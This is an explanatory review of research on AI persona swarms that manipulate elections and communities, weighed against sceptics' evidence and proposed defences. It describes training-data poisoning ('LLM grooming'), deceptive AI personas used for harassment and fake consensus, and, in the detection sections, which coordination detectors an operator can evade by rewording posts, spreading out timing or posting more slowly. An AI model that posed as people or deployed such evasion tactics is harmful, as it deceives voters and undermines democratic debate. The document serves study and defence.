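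Some fake text may be meant for the training data of language models. Companies train these models on text from the web, so an operator who publishes enough copies of a false story might get future models to repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and point to the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, which suggests that the articles are meant to be collected as training data.

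That inference is reasonable, but an operator who failed to attract people could also end up with bad websites and few visitors. The design of the sites isn't evidence that the tactic works, either. That would require evidence that models repeat the network's stories because they trained on them. Copying articles across domains also doesn't require a swarm, since the sites don't need personalities or conversations. The tactic should work best on obscure subjects, where a model has few other sources to learn from.

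Harassment is a more straightforward danger because it doesn't depend on persuading anyone or reaching a large audience. Thousands of AI personas could send a journalist or local politician abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger, and adapt it to the target's reactions. The target will probably read the messages, and may have left public life by the time investigators work out that the accounts are fake.

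According to the article, people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting strangers online and either go quiet or move to private groups. Real people will also be accused of being bots. Users and ranking algorithms may fall back on signs such as fame, follower counts and verification badges, which favour politicians, celebrities and large brands over ordinary people. Some operators may therefore be happy to get caught, because discovery spreads distrust.

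Schroeder and colleagues describe two more extreme possibilities. Swarms could push people who already hold antidemocratic views into acting on them, or persuade selected voters to stay at home. They could also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until the public accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. For the first, Schroeder and colleagues cite the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, in which the players had no political stake in the outcome. They give no reference for the second.

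### Conditions and timing

The Science paper calls these routes to harm "conditional claims", with the harms expected mainly on platforms that reward engagement and coordinated posting without checking where content comes from. The preprint was less cautious, stating that swarms' capabilities "convert into at least five cascading harms".

The paper also lists trends that could reduce the damage. People are becoming more sceptical of unverified content, some rely more on established news outlets, and others are moving to smaller communities. Platforms also have a financial reason to act, because they lose money if users leave, but the paper predicts that they will limit fake accounts only as far as profit requires.

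The move to smaller communities could make manipulation harder or easier. Members of a private group may know each other and spot a stranger quickly, but a fake account that does get in competes with far fewer real people.

The article gives no date or probability for a swarm attack on any election, and describes "the next few years" only as a chance to prepare. Kunst was bolder in an interview with David Gilbert of WIRED, saying that new technology had "made the classic bot approach outdated" (excerpted in FlowingData's *Disinformation swarms*, 2026). Reports from the 2026 midterms don't support this, since they describe Russian bots inflating view counts, a classic bot tactic. The preprint's forecast that people would keep steering swarms in the near term has held up better so far. In October, Walulya and co-authors still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale.

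### The shortage of attention

Six months before the *Science* article appeared, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, and Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, argued in detail that commentators had overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections (Simon and Altay, 2025). Their paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, is about AI and elections in general, so it is not a direct reply to the warning about swarms.

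Simon and Altay describe people's attention as "the main bottleneck". A false post has no effect unless somebody sees it, and people have limited time. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, so making them more cheaply matters only if people want more of them than they can find. They argue that demand is the constraint, because people who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out to support what they already think.

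Even messages that reach people seldom change votes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising in US general elections had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact, which is strong evidence against the idea that repetition alone is enough.

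But an advert is openly an attempt to persuade, while a swarm's posts look like the views of people with nothing to gain. Simon and Altay divide the common fears about AI into six groups, including the amount, quality and personalisation of misinformation, but none of the six is fake agreement among many accounts. Their evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that a swarm could win by posting more, but less strongly against the idea that it could make a minority view look normal.

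Some of their evidence even suggests how a swarm might succeed. Repeating a claim tends to make people believe it, but they report that this effect disappears when people don't trust the source. In one study, repeated false statements by Donald Trump became more believable to Republicans and less believable to Democrats. An account that had spent six months posing as a fellow Republican might benefit from the same trust, provided real Republicans paid attention to it.

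Simon and Altay also doubt that long relationships with AI would change people's politics. They point out that there is little evidence that people adopt their romantic partners' political views, and argue that a chatbot is unlikely to do better. This is a good argument against expecting dramatic conversions. However, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little disagreement for researchers to measure.

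### What happened in the 2024 elections

The sceptics' predictions were largely accurate in 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen of which contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during that year's elections.

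These figures are good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm voters, but a swarm would probably not show up in them. Fact-checkers look at whether a claim is false, not whether the person making it exists. A hundred invented residents who each say they dislike turbines have made no claim that a fact-checker could disprove, and none of their posts needs to go viral. The figures are also two years old, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

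Simon and Altay accept part of this. They write that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtler ones, which are harder to detect. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic* similarly calls the fears of 2024 overblown, but adds that this conclusion might not hold for local elections and may need updating as the technology develops.

### Politicians who mislead people themselves

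Another objection is that bots are a minor problem compared with people in power. "We have plenty coming from politicians," the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said of misinformation in India's 2024 election, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)*. A party leader already has the followers, news coverage and trust of supporters that the operator of a fake account spends months trying to get.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts the experimental evidence that chatbots can change opinions but doubts that people would engage with chatbots in the same way without being paid. He worries more about elected leaders who break the law with impunity, and about governments and news organisations losing public trust by using AI carelessly.

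Schroeder and colleagues agree that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, but they conclude that such politicians may refuse to restrict a technology that helps their own campaigns. The two dangers can also combine, because a politician can pay for a swarm. The election platform that Anthropic found in Malaysia was a commercial product, and a party with a large real following would be well placed to use something similar.

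This objection concerns priorities more than whether swarms are dangerous. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, list restrictive voter ID laws, purges of voter rolls, intimidation and attacks on the press as threats that likely outweigh AI. Officials and journalists have limited time, and any they spend on imaginary swarms leaves less for these threats. The two sides hold similar views on harassment, though. Simon and Altay complain that the focus on elections distracts from AI-assisted abuse of women and minorities, which can drive people out of politics in much the way the *Science* article describes.

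### Warnings that do damage themselves

People can lose faith in an election because they think AI manipulated it, even if it didn't. According to *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025), surveys before the 2024 US election found that a majority of Americans expected AI-generated disinformation to determine the outcome. The paper argues that the panic did more harm to democracy than the AI-made images did.

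*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports a US experiment on the effects of warnings about disinformation. Participants who received a message that indiscriminately stressed the dangers of disinformation came to see it as more dangerous and became more willing to support heavy restrictions on online speech. A more balanced message lowered the perceived threat and did not increase support for restrictions.

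The experiment is good evidence that the tone of a warning matters, but weaker evidence that warnings reduce faith in democracy. People who saw disinformation as a greater threat were also less satisfied with democracy, but this is a correlation, and people already unhappy with their political system may be quicker to believe that someone is manipulating it. The warnings were also about disinformation in general, not AI swarms.

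The *Science* paper is hard to defend against this objection because its own argument includes it. If exposing a swarm spreads distrust, publicising the threat of swarms might too. The preprint acknowledges that teaching people about AI manipulation could make them more resistant but also give operators more fear and doubt to exploit. A resident who has heard that opponents of the wind farm are using bots may start to dismiss real neighbours who oppose it.

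Silence also does harm, since people can't protect themselves from a tactic they have never heard of. Simon and Altay concede that overreacting to AI may prove less harmful in the long run than underreacting. But they worry about what governments would do in the meantime, because a sweeping law against AI manipulation could also restrict legitimate political speech.

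## Defences and how well they have been tested

Schroeder and colleagues want defences to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They don't expect any defence to keep every swarm out, and they assume that operators will adapt to whatever platforms try. Researchers have tested a few of the proposed defences, mainly searching for coordinated accounts with software and removing harmful posts and users. The case for the others, including proof that a user is human, rests mostly on argument.

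### Accounts that behave too much alike

A competent operator can make each fake account look ordinary, so *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) compares accounts with each other. The researchers reasoned that real users act fairly independently, and treated "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. Truong, Flammini and Menczer worked on both this paper and SimSoM.

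An investigator chooses a suspicious kind of behaviour, such as posting the same photos, and lists which accounts did what. Software then links accounts with unusually similar behaviour and looks for clusters. Rare matches count for more, because many unrelated accounts do common things such as mentioning the same celebrity.

In one of their cases, six Twitter accounts passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts were apparently trying to raise money from both sides. In another, accounts repeatedly posted in the same half-hour periods to promote cryptocurrencies.

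Two accounts that match in several kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence of coordination than two that match in only one. Suppose two unconnected accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of using the same rare hashtag, a 1 in 50 chance of posting at the same times, and a 1 in 200 chance of sharing the same photo. If these chances are independent, one unconnected pair in a million will match on all three. But 10,000 unconnected accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 50 pairs would still match by chance. A cluster of thirty accounts that all match each other is much less likely to be a coincidence.

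In practice the coincidences are often related. People at the same protest use the same hashtag and post the same pictures on the same afternoon. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method finds coordination, which may be honest, and doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. It also doesn't show that software runs the accounts. In two of the three cases where they could check, a bot detector rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

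### What happens when every post is different

Older campaigns were easy to catch partly because many of the people running them put little effort into giving each account its own personality. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, this is because they were paid to fake a grassroots movement and didn't care about the cause as real activists do. A language model can vary every post at almost no cost.

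In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this helps the operator. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added 5 to 20 fake channels written by a language model. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four posts pushing an invented story, for example that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid. Because the researchers planted the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find, which researchers studying real campaigns almost never know.

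Each score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector compares | Score against an easy campaign | Score against a harder one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords the post) |
| Shared links | 1 (same link in every post) | Uninformative (no links) |
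| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, but with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague stories without names) |
| Similar meaning | 1 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, vague story) |

An operator can evade the first three detectors without giving anything up. The last one is much harder to evade because it compares the meaning of posts, and it detected campaigns even when half of the channels posted in Russian and half in English.

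But a score of 0.87 makes detection look more reliable than it was. When the fake channels pushed a vague story once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. Real channels that relay the same news agencies looked even more coordinated than the fake ones.

The detector's formula helps explain why slowing down works so well. It rates the link between two channels as

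w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts each channel wrote. Without the division, two big newsrooms that cover the same war would look like conspirators simply because they publish so much. Suppose two fake channels run for 14 days, and each campaign post matches one from the other channel. With four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, w is 56/196, or 0.29. With one campaign post a day, it falls to 14/154, or 0.09.

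### Who gets flagged by mistake

A platform can catch quiet campaigns by lowering the score at which it flags an account, but it will then flag more real users. When the campaign was busy, the meaning-based detector found 80% of the fake channels while flagging at most 0.3% of real ones. To find the same share in the hardest quiet campaign, in which each channel told the story in its own voice, it had to flag 16.6% of real channels.

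In a community of 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, the detector with the lower error rate would flag 80 fakes and about 30 real people, a manageable list for a human moderator. With the higher rate, it would flag the same 80 fakes and more than 1,600 real people, so fewer than one in twenty flagged accounts would be fake.

Error rates also differed between communities. In the quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector that compares wording wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, though the sample had only eight. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that users of such detectors should check the errors separately for each community. A real residents' group whose members all take their arguments from one leaflet about the wind farm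 could easily be mistaken for a swarm.

A successful campaign is harder to tell apart from its audience. The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which AI ran the ordinary channels as well as the campaign's. Some of the ordinary channels started to repeat the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector then flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues propose using simulated swarms to stress-test detectors, but this experiment shows that the results mean little unless the simulated public is as varied as the real one. In the simulation, the meaning-based detector fell from a perfect score to about 0.6 on the same type of campaign. This happened because the ordinary channels all ran on one language model and posted such similar things that their typical coordination score was about 40 times as high as that of real channels. Real platforms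 could develop the same problem if more people let AI write their posts.

### Recognising text written by AI

Platforms could instead try to detect AI-written posts. People are bad at this, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), and software is unreliable on short posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that a cheap round of extra training made a model's social media posts "virtually undetectable" in realistic conditions. Longer posts, such as those on Reddit, may be easier to recognise.

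*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, *PLOS ONE*) tested whether detectors of AI-written text could reveal campaigns when their results were combined across many posts. Grimme mixed GPT-written posts into real streams of messages and ran several detectors on them. The best was RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text. When Grimme then grouped the posts by user, time and topic, the planted campaigns showed up as clear patterns.

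The method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. This result is much harder to interpret than the test with planted campaigns, because there is no record of which real election posts were AI-generated or coordinated. Some of the increase could come from ordinary people using chatbots to write their posts, and some could be detection errors.

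Grouping posts reduces random errors, but it can make systematic ones look more convincing. If a detector tends to mistake a certain style for AI, such as the stiff English of people who learned it at school, its errors will cluster around the people and topics where that style is common. The detector might then mistake an immigrant community discussing a new visa rule for a campaign. The false alarms in Yang and Menczer's fox8 study suggest that such errors can be common.

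Published accuracy figures for bot detectors tend to be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes this to tests that compare bots with randomly chosen users, and recommends comparing them with harmless people who post as often. It also recommends training detectors on one election and testing them on a later one, because detectors often fail once bots change their personas.

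Despite these weaknesses, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and submit to public audits. They prefer looking for coordination to judging content because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. Companies would also have to disclose promptly when they flag an account and provide a process for correcting mistakes. The researchers concede that governments could use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike, and that operators could train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements.

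### Removing posts

Finding a harmful post only helps if the platform removes it before most people have seen it. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, examined how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024, using a public EU database of platforms' moderation decisions. They fitted the delays with the curve

P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

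where P(t) is the share of these posts still online after t days and τ is the average delay. The last column applies the formula to a period of seven days.

| Platform | Average delay (τ) | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 286 days | 98% |

These averages are weak evidence about political manipulation. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and YouTube's average delay for hate speech was only 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. The database also relies on what platforms choose to report, and the researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious.

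To estimate the effect of removal delays, the team added illegal posts to SimSoM and gave each one a fixed chance of removal at every step. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, and the number of people who saw any, by about 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw illegal content fell by only about 60%. With average delays beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

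A law that forces platforms to act quickly on complaints might not help much. Platforms already report a median response time of less than 24 hours after being notified, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone notices the post. Tight deadlines also give platforms a reason to delete posts without reviewing them carefully, especially if they face fines. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, and suggest showing doubtful posts to fewer people while moderators decide.

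Deleting posts is a poor defence against infiltration. A fake account posing as a birdwatcher who dislikes wind turbines posts nothing illegal, and it would keep its followers even if a moderator deleted one of its posts.

### Banning accounts

Verdolotti and colleagues used their recalibrated version of SimSoM to test how well bans work. Researchers usually estimate this by deleting the worst users' posts from old data and counting how much low-quality content is left. That method assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way. The team compared this estimate with simulations in which five users were removed on day 186 of 306 and the others kept choosing what to reshare. They ran the comparison on 30 networks of 50,000 users, with four ways of choosing whom to ban.

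| How the researchers chose the five users | Estimated fall in the share of low-quality content | Fall when other users could react |
|---|---|---|
| Score for spreading low-quality posts, weighted towards recent activity | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Machine-learning model of user behaviour | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Count of low-quality reshares | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Similarity to what other users reshared | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

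After the worst spreaders were removed, the remaining users partly made up for them by resharing low-quality posts from other sources. This reaction offset about 21% and 12% of the expected benefit of the two methods that worked, though the 12% result is only just statistically significant.

Banning 5 of 50,000 users had a remarkably large effect in the recalibrated model, where a handful of users spread much of the bad content. A platform should not expect the same result against infiltration. In the original SimSoM, the 500 fake accounts have roughly equal followings, so banning five would remove about 1% of the problem. To reduce infiltration from the highest level (γ = 0.1) to the equivalent of the default (0.01), a platform would have to find and ban 450 of them.

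The simulation contained no coordinated fake accounts for the last method to find, so its poor result doesn't mean that coordination detection is useless against swarms.

Neither simulation lets a banned operator open new accounts, which a real operator would do first. Software can open a replacement account in seconds, but the operator still loses the banned account's followers, which are harder to build up. This is also why finding fake accounts quickly matters. If a fake account gains 20 real followers a week, it needs 50 weeks to reach the 1,000 followers of SimSoM's worst case. A platform that usually finds such accounts within ten weeks would keep most of them below about 200.

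### Proving that a user is a person

A platform could also make fake accounts harder to open by asking for proof that each user is a person. Checking everyone's identity and showing their real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest accounts that are verified but anonymous.

Cryptographers have known for decades how to limit each person to one account without revealing who owns it, for example with a technique called a blind signature. Suppose a post office issues the signatures. A woman shows her passport at the counter, and her phone sends the post office a random number in scrambled form. The post office signs the number without being able to read it, and does so only once per person. Her phone then unscrambles the number, and the signature remains valid. When she opens an account, the platform checks that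 the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number before. The platform never learns her name, and the post office can't tell which account is hers.

The anonymous method doesn't help people without a passport, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification. Scanning faces or eyes instead would create new privacy risks. A dissident would also have to trust the office checking her identity to use the anonymous method, and in some countries that office would belong to the government she was criticising.

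Criminals can hijack verified accounts, which is why the *Science* paper suggests rechecking users from time to time. Owners can also sell their accounts. If verified accounts cost £20 each, the 14 fake members needed to make up a quarter of a small Facebook group about the wind farm would cost £280, while the more than three million needed to do the same in a national debate among ten million people would cost over £60 million. Verification and the small subscription fees that Schroeder and colleagues propose could therefore make huge swarms unaffordable but do little to deter someone who wants to manipulate a town.

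Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising defences. They cite no trial in which it reduced manipulation.

### Labels and watermarks

In the article that Stuff republished, Menczer asks AI companies and platforms to watermark and label AI-generated content. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can recognise. The operator of a swarm can run a model that doesn't add one, so the labels would mostly appear on posts by honest people, such as a newcomer to the town who uses a chatbot to fix her English. Readers who got used to seeing labels on AI-generated content might also trust a swarm's unlabelled posts more.

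Schroeder and colleagues suggest labelling suspected swarms with an optional "AI shield", which would score posts on the user's own device, briefly explain where they seem to come from, and let the user hide them. Users could share their results anonymously to create an early-warning system. Schroeder and colleagues admit that a swarm could join this system, approve its own propaganda and report its opponents.

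A correct label could make a fake crowd less convincing, even if it does little to weaken a good argument. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the detector is.

### Answering a swarm with AI

If AI accounts can mislead a community, honest ones might be able to inform it, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two would compete on equal terms. Posts that provoke fear and outrage tend to spread better than civil ones, and honest campaigners can't pose as many different members of the community.

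The paper does consider AI accounts that openly state what they are and who runs them. These could correct false claims or warn a community about a campaign. But the paper calls this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use it to drown out dissent or promote itself. It would allow such accounts only with independent oversight, published criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and clear labels. They should also act only where someone has verified that manipulation is happening, because their replies could otherwise crowd out the people they are meant to protect.

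Some evidence suggests it could work, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand's chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But correcting a claim is different from correcting a false impression of what the neighbours think, and an honest poll of the town would probably correct that impression better than any chatbot. The simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues supports the warning about verification, since its contrarian moderators could make polarisation worse when there were no manipulators to oppose.

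### Cutting the profits

Some people manipulate online communities for money. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to stop paying for content that malicious swarms spread, to ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and to publish audited figures on bot traffic. Menczer also wants to restrict earnings from fake engagement. These policies would hurt scammers and content farms most. They would affect a foreign intelligence service less, because it doesn't need advertising revenue, and the same is true of the company that wants to stop the wind farm, because it makes its money if the council votes no.

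Sellers of fake followers and ready-made campaigns might be a better target, because governments and companies hire them too. The *Science* paper calls disrupting this market a priority but doesn't test how a crackdown would affect prices or demand.

Platforms have little reason to cooperate voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues suggest barring uncooperative platforms from advertising markets or app stores. That would put pressure on companies, but it would also give whoever decides which ones to bar a great deal of power over public debate.

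### Access to data and the proposed Observatory

Menczer calls rules that give researchers access to platform data "a first step". Without this access, outsiders can't look for coordination, check a platform's claims or find out how often a detector wrongly flags real people. Even a legal duty to report may not be enough. In the EU's moderation database, Truong and colleagues could see when a post went up and when the platform restricted it, but not when the platform first noticed it or how many people it reached. They want platforms to add this information.

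Schroeder and colleagues also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence about influence campaigns in a standard form. Participants would share limited, privacy-protecting data, which approved researchers could analyse in secure environments. Journalists and whistleblowers would also contribute. An impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to impose penalties.

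An Observatory could combine what AI companies, platforms and police each know, for example by matching the instructions someone gave a chatbot with the accounts that posted the results. But it would depend on those companies for data, and a government that benefits from a campaign is unlikely to welcome a report about it.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content "in a timely manner" and to remove it "expeditiously", but sets no deadline in hours. Truong and colleagues describe earlier, stricter laws in Germany and Austria that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days to remove other illegal ones. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar French law, partly because the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge to rule.

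These rules hardly affect a swarm whose posts are legal, but other parts of the Act are more relevant. Articles 34 and 35, as adopted in 2022, require the largest platforms to assess risks to elections, including from inauthentic use of their services, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 40 gives approved researchers a way to obtain data about such risks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. None of these articles requires platforms to make users prove they are people.

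A California law passed in 2018 forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The duty falls on whoever uses the bot, not the platform, so enforcing the law requires identifying the operator. Menczer wrote in February 2026 that the Trump administration has aimed to reduce regulation of AI and social media.
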